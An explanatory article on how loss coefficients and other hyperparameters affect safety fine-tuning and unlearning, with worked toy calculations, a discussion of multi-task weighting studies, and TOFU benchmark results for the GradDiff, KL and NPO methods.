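# Hyperparameter sensitivity in safety fine-tuning: loss coefficients, search cost and the reliability of reported best settings

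## What loss coefficients are and how they are chosen

Safety fine-tuning is further training of an existing language model to reduce harmful behaviour or remove hazardous knowledge while keeping the model useful. Many methods pursue both aims by adding together two or more training scores, each multiplied by a number called its loss coefficient. Developers choose these numbers largely by trial and error, and the resulting model can depend on them as much as on the method. A loss coefficient is a hyperparameter, meaning a setting that the developer fixes before training begins. Hyperparameter sensitivity is how much results change when such settings change.

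### From one loss to a sum of losses

A language model uses its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers, to compute a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word in a text. Pre-training sets these parameters using an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then adjusts them using a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the developer wants.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower a score called the loss. For a prompt x and a target answer y, the loss is usually −log p(y|x), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y. The loss is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. At each step, the training program uses the gradient of the loss to find which direction to move each parameter, moves them all slightly, and then goes on to the next batch of examples.

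One loss covers only the behaviour in its own examples. If a developer trains only on refusals of dangerous requests, the model may begin to refuse harmless ones too, since no example counts against that. Training only on a customer's mathematics problems carries the opposite risk, that earlier safety behaviour fades. So most methods put both concerns into one sum:

L = L_safety + λ L_utility

Here L_safety is low when the model behaves safely on the safety examples, L_utility is low when it still performs well on ordinary tasks, and λ is the loss coefficient. Raising λ gives L_utility more weight in each training step, so the model keeps more of its ability but usually loses some of the safety gain. Training uses only the safety term when λ = 0, and that term has little effect when λ is very large.

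Unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, and its two terms are computed on two collections of text. The forget set contains what the model should lose, and the retain set contains material on which its behaviour should stay the same. *UnlearningSoup* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GradDiff, short for gradient difference, as its baseline. GradDiff's safety term is the ordinary loss on the forget set with a minus sign in front, so training makes those answers less likely. Its utility term is the ordinary loss on the retain set, multiplied by λ.

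Other authors split a fixed total weight between the terms. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) writes four defences for models that customers fine-tune in the form α L_safety + (1 − α) L_utility. Dividing by α turns this into the first form with λ = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1 and α = 0.8 to λ = 0.25. Comparing papers that use different forms requires care, because raising α favours safety whereas raising λ favours usefulness. Equal steps in α are also unequal steps in λ. Going from α = 0.5 to 0.6 cuts λ by a third, while going from 0.9 to 0.95 cuts it by more than half. The mix of training data can also act as a coefficient. If a developer adds safety examples to a customer's dataset so that they make up a tenth of it, and averages the loss over all examples, the effect is the same as setting α = 0.1, even if the loss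 has no explicit coefficient.

A loss with two terms needs only one coefficient, because the result depends mostly on the ratio between the terms' weights. In plain gradient descent, doubling both coefficients has the same effect as doubling the size of every step. Most language models are trained with Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's gradients, so the doubling almost cancels out. *MoMaTune* (2026), which describes a method for training language models on numerical records, treats two coefficients as a single ratio for this reason. A loss with three terms has two ratios to set, and a loss with four has three.

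A coefficient alone is a poor guide to its term's influence, which depends on the coefficient multiplied by the size of the term's gradient. Terms can differ enormously in scale. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) lists coefficients of 10,000,000 for one term, 0.5 for two others and 0.0001 for another in a method for analysing a trained model's parameters. The largest of these is a hundred billion times the smallest, but the influence of the two terms need not differ by that factor. For the same reason, a value of λ that suits one model or dataset may not suit another, even when the formula is identical.

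### What else can move the result

The method's own coefficients are one group of settings. Every training run also has general ones:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each step
- the batch size, the number of examples behind each step
- the number of epochs, or passes through the data
- the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the order of the examples.

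These settings interact with λ. A coefficient that preserves usefulness over two epochs may fail to do so over ten, because the safety term has five times as many steps to change the model. The seed is unusual because no value of it is better in a way that would carry over to new data, so a developer who tries five seeds and keeps the best is selecting for luck.

The evaluation also has settings, which are not hyperparameters in the strict sense because they change the score but not the model. Zhang and colleagues measure safety by the attack success rate, the percentage of malicious instructions that the model fails to refuse. They take the instructions from the HEx-PHI collection and use an automatic judge, the HarmBench classifier, to identify harmful answers. With other instructions or a stricter judge, the same model could get a different score, so two papers that report the same λ may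 report different results because their evaluations differ.

Google's *A scientific approach to improving model performance* sorts hyperparameters into scientific, nuisance and fixed ones, according to their role in an experiment. If a team wants to know which of two unlearning methods is better, the choice of method is the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate is a nuisance hyperparameter because the team isn't studying it, but each method may need a different value to perform at its best. The number of epochs might be fixed for both methods, in which case the conclusion holds only for that number. The role of the loss coefficient λ can likewise change from scientific to nuisance depending on what a study is comparing.

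### Searching for a setting

If training could adjust λ along with the model's parameters, it would push λ towards zero, because that removes a positive term from the loss. Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024) note in *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* that training a simpler classifier jointly with its penalty coefficient likewise returns the smallest coefficient allowed, whatever the data. Developers must therefore choose λ by comparing scores on a validation set, which is held out from training. Because they use that set to select the best model, they need a third set, the test set, for an unbiased estimate of its quality.

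A trial is one complete training run at one combination of hyperparameters, followed by an evaluation. Both parts take compute. For GradDiff on a Llama model with one billion parameters, which is very small by current standards, Yang and colleagues report that training took about ten and a half minutes, the full set of scores took under three minutes, and a single quick score took about three seconds. The search budget is the number of trials a developer can run, or the compute available for them.

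People often start by setting loss coefficients by hand, based on experience. *Prototype Guided Post-pretraining for Single-Cell Representation Learning* (2026), a biology paper, describes a common routine of choosing coefficients that make the loss terms roughly equal in size, then refining them with a coarse search on held-out data. Some developers do less tuning. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) presents a model that screens text for safety. Its developers set the loss coefficients by intuition because they judged that the possible gain didn't justify an extensive search. They later checked their choice by varying the coefficients one at a time. This check takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can miss a better combination that requires changing two coefficients together.

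In grid search, the developer lists a few values for each hyperparameter and runs every combination. The number of trials is therefore the product of the lengths of the lists (Bergstra and Bengio, 2012, *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*). Five values of λ, four learning rates and three epoch counts make 60 trials. At about 13 minutes per trial, as for the small Llama model, these take about 13 hours of computing, or 39 with three seeds for each combination. Coefficient values usually go up by a constant factor (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10) because the developer often doesn't know the right order of magnitude.

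Random search draws each trial's settings at random from ranges that the developer chooses. It has an advantage over grid search when only one or two hyperparameters matter much, which is hard to know beforehand. Bergstra and Bengio illustrate this with nine trials over two hyperparameters, only one of which is important. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important one, whereas nine random draws test nine. The gap widens quickly as hyperparameters are added. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calculates that with 60 trials over six hyperparameters, a grid can test only about two values of each, while random search tests 60. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) points out that the user must set a budget for random search explicitly, because it has no fixed set of combinations to finish. The same text notes that random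 search is harder to reproduce and makes the effect of any one hyperparameter harder to see.

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished trials to choose the next one. *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Snoek, Larochelle and Adams, 2012) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the score at every untried setting and the uncertainty of each estimate. The program then runs the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, which favours settings with good predicted scores and settings about which little is known. The extra calculation between trials is worthwhile because each trial is a whole training run. However, the trials run mostly one after another, while a grid or random search can run all of its trials at once on separate machines.

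### Two scores and one choice

All three methods need to know what "best" means. In ordinary training there is often one main score, such as accuracy, and the highest wins. Safety fine-tuning has at least two scores that pull against each other, so somebody must decide how much usefulness may be lost for how much safety. Take an invented example, in which the original model scores 62 on a test of usefulness:

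| λ | Harmful answers (%) | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 38 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 51 |
| 1 | 9 | 58 |
| 3 | 22 | 61 |
| 10 | 41 | 62 |

No row beats another in both columns. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one, and Franceschi and colleagues define the Pareto front as the set of options that no other option dominates. All five rows lie on this front, so the data alone are not enough to choose between them.

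A developer can decide which values of λ are acceptable by setting limits on harmfulness and usefulness. Suppose the model may give harmful answers to at most 10% of the test requests and must score at least 50 for usefulness. Then λ = 0.3 and λ = 1 both pass. The working range is the set of hyperparameter values at which a method meets both its safety and its usefulness criteria, and here it runs at least from 0.3 to 1. If the usefulness limit rises to 55, only λ = 1 passes among the values tried, and at 60 none of them do. The training runs are the same in all three cases, so a claim that a method is stable or fragile means little until its author states the criteria. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar range, the "optimal α interval", in which usefulness gains stay significant and the loss of safety stays under control.

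A developer can also build a limit into the search by looking for the setting that gives the most useful model while keeping the rate of harmful answers below a threshold. Franceschi and colleagues describe a form of Bayesian optimisation that does this by multiplying each candidate's expected improvement by the estimated probability that it stays within the limit.

The other common solution is to combine the scores into one selection metric, which the developer uses to choose the best trial. Yang and colleagues use a deviation score, 100 × √(F² + (1 − R)²), where F and R measure how readily the model reproduces the texts of the forget set and the retain set, respectively. Lower is better, and a perfect score is 0. The formula includes a value judgment about how to trade forgetting against retention. A model with F = 0.10 and R = 0.60 scores 41.2, and one with F = 0.30 and R = 0.72 scores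 41.0. The second scores slightly better although it reproduces the forget set far more readily, and a developer whose forget set held instructions for a weapon would surely choose the first. The selection metric may also differ from the scores in the published table. Yang and colleagues choose a model with this quick measure, then report broader measures for it.

A paper on a safety method typically reports one setting and one row of scores for it. How much a reader can build on those scores depends on the answers to three questions. The first is why a small change in a coefficient that balances two loss terms with opposed gradients can spoil the results. The second is how much search it takes to find a setting that works, and whether the search has to be repeated for every new model or dataset. The third is what a reported best setting shows about the method, given that the best of many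 trials tends to look better than it would on a second run. Franceschi and colleagues want authors to publish the search method, the resources it used and the ranges it covered, and readers can't answer the third question without this information.

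## Why a small change in a coefficient can change the result

Changing λ by a tenth changes the trained model only slightly for some pairs of losses, but makes a usable model unusable for others. The effect depends on the shapes of the two losses, the size of their gradients during training, and the other settings of the run. Small calculations can show the effect of each factor separately, although in real fine-tuning they occur together.

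### A loss with no lowest point

In unlearning with GradDiff, the negated loss on a forget-set text with probability p is log p, which has no lower bound. It is about −4.6 at p = 0.01 and about −9.2 at p = 0.0001, and it keeps falling long after the model has stopped producing the text.

One adjustable number is enough to show the consequence. Let θ be the distance that training has moved the model in some direction, and let the total loss be

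L(θ) = −½aθ² + λ · ½bθ²

The term with a stands for forgetting, and it falls without limit as θ grows. The term with b stands for damage to the retain set. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 + η(a − λb) at every step, so after T steps

θ_T = θ_0 (1 + η(a − λb))^T

With a = 1, b = 0.5, θ_0 = 0.1, η = 0.1 and T = 500, the results are:

| λ | Multiplier per step | θ after 500 steps | Damage to the retain set, ½bθ² |
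|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 0.995 | 0.008 | 0.00002 |
| 2.0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0025 |
| 1.9 | 1.005 | 1.2 | 0.37 |
| 1.8 | 1.01 | 14.5 | 52 |

Lowering λ from 2.1 to 1.8, a cut of about 14%, makes θ almost 1,800 times larger. No value of λ gives a stable compromise. When λ is above 2, θ shrinks towards zero and the model forgets nothing, but when λ is below 2, θ grows for as long as training lasts.

Suppose the developer wants θ = 1. The run reaches this value after about 462 steps with λ = 1.9, 231 with λ = 1.8, and 93 with λ = 1.5, so any of these coefficients works if the developer stops training at the right step. The learning rate matters just as much. Using λ = 1.8 with η = 0.05 gives exactly the same run as λ = 1.9 with η = 0.1, because η(a − λb) is 0.005 in both. The stopping time and the learning rate therefore control the final θ, which the developer expected the coefficient to control.

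If the forget term levels off, λ again controls where θ settles. Replacing −½θ² with −½θ²/(1 + θ²) keeps the term from falling below −½, and for any λ between 0 and 2 there is a resting point where (1 + θ²)² = 2/λ. θ settles at 0.16 for λ = 1.9, 0.23 for λ = 1.8 and 0.64 for λ = 1. Small changes in λ now have moderate effects, and extra steps do no harm once θ has settled. A retain loss that rises steeply enough can also stop θ from growing, so an unbounded forget term doesn't ruin every run. But when the forget term is unbounded, a reported λ is of little use to a reader without the number of steps and the learning rate.

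### The shape of the trade-off curve

A coefficient can also behave like a switch when both losses have a lowest point, because of the shape of their Pareto front, a curve on a graph with one loss on each axis. Each value of λ selects the point on this curve where the weighted sum of the losses is smallest.

*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in standard theory, the minimum of a weighted sum of losses always lies on the Pareto front if all the weights are positive. The converse requires every loss to be convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Each point on the front can then be reached with some set of weights.

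For the convex losses x² and (1 − x)², the weighted sum x² + λ(1 − x)² has its minimum at x = λ/(1 + λ), which moves smoothly with λ. The losses x and √(1 − x²), for x between 0 and 1, have a concave front, a quarter circle that bulges away from the point where both losses are zero. Their weighted sum x + λ√(1 − x²) equals λ at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, and its minimum is always at one of these two ends. The minimum therefore jumps from x = 0 to x = 1 as λ rises past 1.

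| λ | Losses at the minimum, convex front | Losses at the minimum, concave front |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.22 and 0.28 | 0 and 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.27 and 0.23 | 1 and 0 |

On the concave front, the solution jumps from one end to the other at λ = 1. No value of λ gives the balanced point, where both losses are about 0.71, even though it is also on the front. At λ = 1, that point has the highest weighted sum on the front.

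On the concave pair, the result also depends on where the run starts. Gradient descent moves x to 0 from any start below 1/√(1 + λ²) and to 1 from any start above it. This threshold is 0.74 for λ = 0.9 and 0.67 for λ = 1.1. A run that starts at x = 0.7 therefore ends at x = 0 for λ = 0.9 and at x = 1 for λ = 1.1, while a run that starts at 0.8 ends at x = 1 for both. *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, a 2021 blog post by Jonas Degrave and Korshunova, describes the same behaviour on a concave front, where tuning the coefficient changes only how many starting points lead to each end. They add that most real fronts probably mix convex and concave stretches, so a slight adjustment can move the solution to a distant part of the curve. A developer who sees only the total loss cannot tell this from ordinary sensitivity and may settle for stopping the run halfway. Adjusting λ automatically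 during training doesn't solve the problem. In a follow-up post, Degrave and Korshunova had the program adjust λ until one loss met a set limit, but on the concave front some runs ended well outside that limit.

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that some trained networks have fronts like those in the drawn examples. They studied linear networks that predict several quantities from the same input through a shared layer. When the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, so the front is a single point and any weights will find it. When the layer is narrower, improving one task can worsen another, and in general no weighting reaches some of the balanced solutions. Hu and colleagues fitted 100,000 networks with random weightings to three tasks from a robotics dataset, using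 a shared layer only one unit wide. The solutions clustered near the corners and edges of the front, where the network does well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two algorithms that choose a direction from the separate gradients, instead of adding up the losses, reached the middle.

The proof covers only linear networks whose shared layer is either one unit wide or one unit short of the number of tasks. For the one-unit layer, a weighted sum reaches the whole Pareto front if the targets' signs can be flipped so that no two of the best predictions correlate negatively. This is always possible with two tasks, because flipping one sign is enough. A linear model with one safety term and one utility term therefore avoids the failure that Hu and colleagues found with three tasks. A language model is far from linear, so this result does not establish the shape of its front.

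Hu and colleagues also describe getting around a concave front by keeping two trained models and picking one at random for each input. The average losses then lie on the straight line between the two models' results. In the quarter-circle example, an even mixture of the two ends has average losses of 0.5 and 0.5, lower than the 0.71 and 0.71 at the balanced point. This would work poorly for safety, because if one end is a model that answers harmful requests, half of all requests would still go to it.

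### Terms of different size

*TRACE* (2026) describes a model for reading electrocardiograms that is trained with two losses, one ranging from 0.02 to 0.05 and the other from 4 to 8. Scaling the small loss up to match the large one could require a coefficient anywhere from 80 (4/0.05) to 400 (8/0.02). *TRACE* instead uses weights learned during training, with an extra term to keep them from shrinking to zero.

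Xin and colleagues found a smaller mismatch between loss sizes in CityScapes, a set of street photographs used to train networks to label objects and estimate distance. The labelling loss is about ten times the distance loss. Most of the models with the best test results were trained with a labelling weight below 0.2 out of a total of 1, so a developer who searched only near equal weights would have missed them.

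Equal losses can have different gradients, and the gradients change as the model learns. For the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the target word, the gradient with respect to that word's raw score has size 1 − p. Suppose a model starts by giving the words of a refusal a probability of 0.5 and the words of ordinary answers a probability of 0.9. At λ = 1 the gradients are 0.5 and 0.1, so the safety term's gradient is five times as large as the utility term's. If the refusal words later reach 0.99 while ordinary answers stay at 0.9, the safety term's gradient falls to 0.01 and the utility term's is ten times as large, even though λ is still 1.

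Negating the loss makes the gradient grow during training instead of shrinking, from 0.1 to 0.99 as the probability of a forget-set text falls from 0.9 to 0.01. A value of λ that balances GradDiff in the first steps may therefore be ten times too small later.

A gradient's size is also separate from its direction. Two large gradients do not interfere with each other if they point in unrelated directions, but gradients that point in opposite directions cancel wholly or partly. *Bounded Precision-Geometry Scaling for Robust Multi-Task Learning under Loss Scale Mismatch* (2026) also separates the two, rescaling the losses and leaving conflicts of direction to other techniques.

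### What the Adam optimiser corrects

Adam divides by a running measure of the gradients, which can cancel a change in the size of a loss, but not when another loss trains the same parameters through the same optimiser. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) tests this on a small problem with two tasks, multiplying one loss by 10 and the other by 0.01. With a single Adam optimiser, the rescaling changes the first step for parameters the tasks share, but not for those that serve only one task. It has no effect on any parameter when each task has its own Adam optimiser, and it affects every parameter under plain gradient descent. In most safety fine-tuning, both terms train the same parameters through one optimiser, so λ still sets the balance between them.

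Adam can make the result more sensitive to the coefficient λ. If a parameter's safety gradient is 1 and its utility gradient, which λ multiplies, is −0.8, the weighted sum is 0.04 at λ = 1.2 and −0.04 at λ = 1.3. Plain gradient descent takes a tiny step in either case. Adam divides the gradient by a running measure of its size, so if the gradients hold steady, it takes a full-sized step, in opposite directions for the two values of λ. In practice, the gradients vary from batch to batch, which enlarges the running measure and reduces the effect.

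The unbounded loss from the start of this section is the extreme case. Its gradient is always −(a − λb) times θ, and Adam divides out the magnitude of that constant. The runs at λ = 1.9, 1.8 and 1 are therefore identical, apart from the effect of the tiny number Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. All runs with λ above 2 are likewise identical to each other, so the only thing about λ that affects the result is whether it is above or below 2.

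### Coefficients that depend on one another

Many methods have three or more loss terms, in which case the safe values of one coefficient depend on the others. Suppose the same example has a third term, λ₂ · ½cθ² with c = 0.25, that penalizes drift from the original model. θ now stops growing once λb + λ₂c reaches a, so the threshold for λ is 2 − λ₂/2. It is 2 when λ₂ = 0, 1.5 when λ₂ = 1 and 1 when λ₂ = 2. A developer who holds λ₂ at 1 and varies λ from 1.6 to 2.4 will see no failure and may conclude that λ hardly matters. With λ₂ = 0, the same sweep crosses the threshold halfway through, at λ = 2.

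The learning rate sets an upper limit on λ. In the two-term version, if λ is above 2(1 + 2/η), each step overshoots zero by more than the last, and θ grows again with alternating signs. That limit is 42 for η = 0.1 but only 6 for η = 1. So giving the usefulness term too much weight can damage the model's usefulness, and this happens at a lower weight when the learning rate is higher.

Xin and colleagues measured this kind of interaction in machine translation. They trained 54 small models to translate English into both French and Chinese, using nine mixtures of the two languages and six learning rates. The share of each language in the training data acts as its loss coefficient. A poor learning rate made the entire trade-off curve between the two languages worse. A developer who tunes the mixture at a poor learning rate can therefore find the best mixture for that rate and still get a worse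 model than a better rate would allow.

They also asked how much the best result depends on which learning rates a developer happens to try. They simulated searches over three values, each ten times the last, and shifted the starting value from one search to the next. The best result varied between these ordinary-looking searches with a standard deviation six to seven times as large as that from repeating a single setting with different random seeds, so error bars from repeated seeds would have missed most of the variation.

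### Fixed weights against more complex methods

These difficulties also arise outside safety. *You Only Train Once* (2025) reports that, in a quick check of 20 papers from the computer vision conference CVPR 2024, 10 used a weighted sum of different losses for training. Researchers in multi-task learning, who train one network for several jobs at once, have designed many algorithms to replace fixed weights. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) describes the main ones. PCGrad, for instance, checks whether two tasks' gradients conflict and, if they do, removes the opposing part from each. MGDA looks for a step that lowers every loss at once. Most of these algorithms need a separate gradient for each task, which takes extra time and memory.

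Kurin and colleagues then compared several of these algorithms with simply adding the losses, with every weight set to 1. No algorithm consistently beat the plain sum in image recognition or reinforcement learning when the sum was used with standard protections against overfitting, such as early stopping. On an image task with two overlapping digits, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped after ten runs of each. Kurin and colleagues suspect the complex algorithms had helped mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less compute also do.

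Xin and colleagues reached a similar result by tuning the weights. In the French and Chinese experiment, every specialised algorithm produced a trade-off on the same curve as training with fixed task weights. Some of these algorithms adjust the weights during training, but in most runs the weights barely changed. MGDA cut the training speed from 11.5 steps a second to 4.8. A model with four times as many layers, trained with fixed weights, ran slightly faster than MGDA and improved the trade-off across the whole curve.

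Earlier papers found large gains, but their results for the same baseline varied. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to predict, published error rates for the plain weighted sum ran from 8.71% to 9.99%. That range is wider than the differences between methods in the tests by Xin and colleagues, where the weighted sum, MGDA and PCGrad lay only 0.3 percentage points apart and their order changed with the learning rate. Xin and colleagues think that weak tuning of the baselines explains much of the discrepancy, along with papers that reported validation scores instead of test scores.

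The theory from Hu and colleagues is consistent with these experiments, and they say they don't mean to refute them. A weighted sum can in principle miss part of the Pareto front and still match every other method tried on a given problem. No one has yet explained why it works so well on deep networks, which lack the convexity that would guarantee success.

The finding applies only partly to safety fine-tuning. It is good evidence against assuming that adaptive weights must be better than tuned fixed ones. But the supervised tasks in both studies have losses with a lowest value, and neither study included anything like GradDiff's negated loss. Xin and colleagues also found a case in which the training losses were a poor guide for choosing weights. For English to Romanian and French, the training losses formed a clear trade-off curve, but on test data a mixture of about 30% to 70% was best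 for both languages, because the small Romanian dataset made overfitting likely. Unlearning also has a mismatch between training loss and test score.

### One coefficient on several tasks

Zhang and colleagues ran the closest test of these ideas on a language model's safety, varying the coefficient α while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task. The optimal range of α was fairly wide for writing database queries but narrow for mathematics, where safety fell sharply outside the range. Some tasks' ranges barely overlapped, so a provider that accepts all kinds of customer data could struggle to find one α that works for every customer.

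It is unclear whether a larger α makes the model safer in this work. In the equation, α multiplies the safety loss, so a larger α should increase safety, but the accompanying text says that utility improves and safety degrades as α increases. Nothing else in the paper settles which is right. The comparison of interval widths holds either way, because replacing α with 1 − α reverses each interval without changing its length, but the meaning of a specific value depends on which reading is correct. A developer who copied α = 0.8 under the wrong reading would give the safety term a quarter of the utility term's weight instead of the intended four times its weight.

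Mathematics may have the narrow interval because fine-tuning improves the model's skill less on that task. The score rose from 0.77 to 0.85 on mathematics and from 0.26 to 0.98 on database queries, where a model can lose much of the improvement and still show a significant one. Greater damage to safety is a less likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also found that five epochs of ordinary fine-tuning with no defence raised the same Llama model's attack success rate from 1.5% to only 7.6% on mathematics, compared with 28.5% on the database task. They don't test the explanation based on skill, and their definition of the interval sets no numerical thresholds for "significant" gains in utility or "controlled" losses of safety, so different limits could change the widths.

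Longer training also raised the attack success rate. With SafeTune, a defence that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, the Llama model's attack success rate on the database task was 20.0% after five epochs, 28.0% after ten and 38.5% after twenty. The other three weighted defences showed the same pattern.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the angle between the safety and utility gradients during training. For mathematics and database queries, the two gradients conflicted in most steps and agreed in some, so a fixed α has to balance a changing amount of conflict. Their own method, SPF (safety-preserving fine-tuning), has no α. When the gradients conflict, it removes the part of the utility gradient that lies along the main safety directions, much as PCGrad does for pairs of tasks.

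On a mixture of mathematics problems and harmful examples, SPF reduced the attack success rate to 0.0%, with a mathematics score of 0.847. DeepAlign, the best of the weighted defences, had 1.5% and 0.836, while SafeTune had 29.4% and 0.827. The two weighted methods differ far more in attack success rate than DeepAlign and SPF do. SPF also has a setting, the number of safety directions to remove. Removing 10 to 20 worked well, but removing 100 or more made the model noticeably worse at mathematics.

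## Unlearning on the TOFU benchmark: finding the balance and what the search costs

Language models can memorise private details, copyrighted passages and hazardous instructions from their training text. Retraining without the unwanted text would solve the problem, but it costs too much to repeat for every request, so developers turn to unlearning. Much of the evidence on how hard it is to balance forgetting against retention comes from one small benchmark, TOFU.

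### The benchmark and three objectives

TOFU, which Maini and colleagues released in 2024, consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictional authors, with 20 for each. Its creators had GPT-4 write the profiles and filtered out any real authors. A developer first fine-tunes a model on all the pairs, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the data) while keeping its ability to answer questions about the rest. Because the authors are fictional, the model has had little chance to learn about them anywhere else.

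Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tested several ways of measuring what remains in the model after unlearning and preferred extraction strength. This measure depends on how many of an answer's opening words the model must be given, along with the question, before it completes the rest exactly. If the answer has 20 words and the model needs the first 5, the extraction strength is 1 − 5/20 = 0.75. It should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Extraction strength was the most robust measure when they attacked the unlearned models, for example by briefly retraining them on the forgotten answers.

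They compared six methods, three of which matter most here. Written as a formula, GradDiff's loss is:

L_GradDiff = mean over forget set of log p(y|x) + λ · mean over retain set of −log p(y|x)

The KL variant keeps the forget term but penalises any change from the original model's predictions on the retain set. It measures the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

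L_KL = mean over forget set of log p(y|x) + λ · mean over retain set of KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ stands for the probabilities from the original model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) replaces the forget term, which in the other two has no lower bound:

L_NPO = (2/β) · mean over forget set of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) + λ · mean over retain set of KL(p ‖ p₀)

NPO's forget term cannot fall below 0. Its gradient equals GradDiff's multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β), where r = p/p₀ is the answer's probability relative to its original value. This factor is 1 at the start of training for every β and shrinks as the model forgets. When the probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the factor is 0.77 for β = 0.1, 0.18 for β = 0.5 and 0.02 for β = 1. A larger β therefore makes the forgetting gradient fade sooner. The other coefficient, λ, controls how strongly training protects everything else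 the model knows.

Long answers reach that point early. If the probability of each word in a 20-word answer drops by a fifth, the probability of the whole answer drops to about 1% of its original value. Wang and colleagues found that, as a model was forgetting 5% of the authors, the factor fell to nearly 0 soon after the first of five epochs. Extraction strength barely moved after that. They conclude that NPO often stops before the model has forgotten enough, whereas gradient ascent, which uses GradDiff's forget term with no retain term, continues until the model is useless.

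### Comparing methods at equal retention

When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget 5% of the authors, the KL variant cut extraction strength on the forget set from 0.77 to 0.00, and NPO cut it to 0.09. On the retain set, the KL variant cut extraction strength from 0.83 to 0.20, while NPO cut it only to 0.50, so neither method did better on both sets.

Wang and colleagues get round this by calibrating every model before comparing it. They mix the parameters of the original model θ₀ with those of the unlearned model θ:

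θ_mixed = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ

The mixed model is the original model at α = 0 and the unlearned model at α = 1. (This α is unrelated to the loss coefficient α in earlier sections.) A binary search finds the largest α at which the mixed model keeps a fixed share of the original extraction strength on the retain set, 90% for Llama-2-7B and 95% for the smaller Phi-1.5. Retention is then roughly equal across methods, so the method with the lower extraction strength on the forget set ranks higher. In the example above, the KL variant and NPO both end with an extraction strength of 0.72 on the retain set, and with 0.10 and 0.11 respectively on the forget set, so the apparent difference between them nearly disappears.

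They then tried eight values of λ for each method on both models and all three forget sets, 144 combinations in all. These are some of the results for Llama-2-7B after calibration, with lower values meaning more complete forgetting:

| λ | GradDiff, 5% | GradDiff, 10% | KL, 5% | NPO (β = 0.5), 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
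| 10 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

From these tests, Wang and colleagues recommend λ = 2 for GradDiff, λ = 10 for the KL variant, and λ = 20 with β = 0.5 for NPO. NPO's inventors had suggested λ = 1. On the 5% forget set, λ = 1 leaves NPO far behind a tuned GradDiff, while λ = 50 makes it the best of the three. A paper that compared the methods at λ = 1 would have ranked GradDiff first and might have attributed the difference to the form of the loss.

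GradDiff's best λ depends on the size of the forget set. Raising λ from 2 to 4 improves the score from 0.34 to 0.09 on the 5% forget set but worsens it from 0.10 to 0.32 on the 10% set, although the model, the loss and the kind of data are the same. The recommended λ = 2 is therefore a compromise. On the 5% set, it makes GradDiff look more than three times worse than the KL variant, even though the two methods score almost the same when each uses its best value.

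The results contain an accidental repeat that gives a rough indication of the noise. Wang and colleagues tuned NPO in two steps, first varying β with λ fixed at 1 and then varying λ with β fixed at 0.5, so both steps included the combination λ = 1, β = 0.5. On the 5% forget set, it scored 0.50 in one step and 0.61 in the other. A difference of 0.11 between nominally identical settings makes the choice between λ = 10 and λ = 20 for the KL variant meaningless. GradDiff's two reversals are about twice that size, so they are probably real, but confirming them would require repeated seeds. NPO's improvement from λ = 1 to λ = 20 is far too large to dismiss as noise.

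The calibration has weaknesses. Keeping 90% of the original retention should leave every model at 0.745 or above, but the six methods' scores at 5% range from 0.71 to 0.78. The ranking of methods can also depend on the share of retention required, although Wang and colleagues say it does not. The ranking is roughly stable for Phi-1.5, but for Llama-2-7B their figures show GradDiff well ahead of NPO when the share is 60% (0.003 against 0.28) and well behind when it is 90% (0.33 against 0.12). The share decides which of these two methods does better, and choosing it is a value judgment, like setting the usefulness limit in a working range.

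The general training settings mattered as much as λ. For the KL variant at 5%, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.10 at a learning rate of 0.00001, 0.54 at ten times that rate and 0.41 at a tenth of it. With fewer epochs than the usual five, it was 0.58 after one, 0.02 after two and 0.01 after three. At 10%, one epoch worked best. These figures fit the calculation with a single adjustable number, which showed that an unbounded forget term makes results depend on when training stops.

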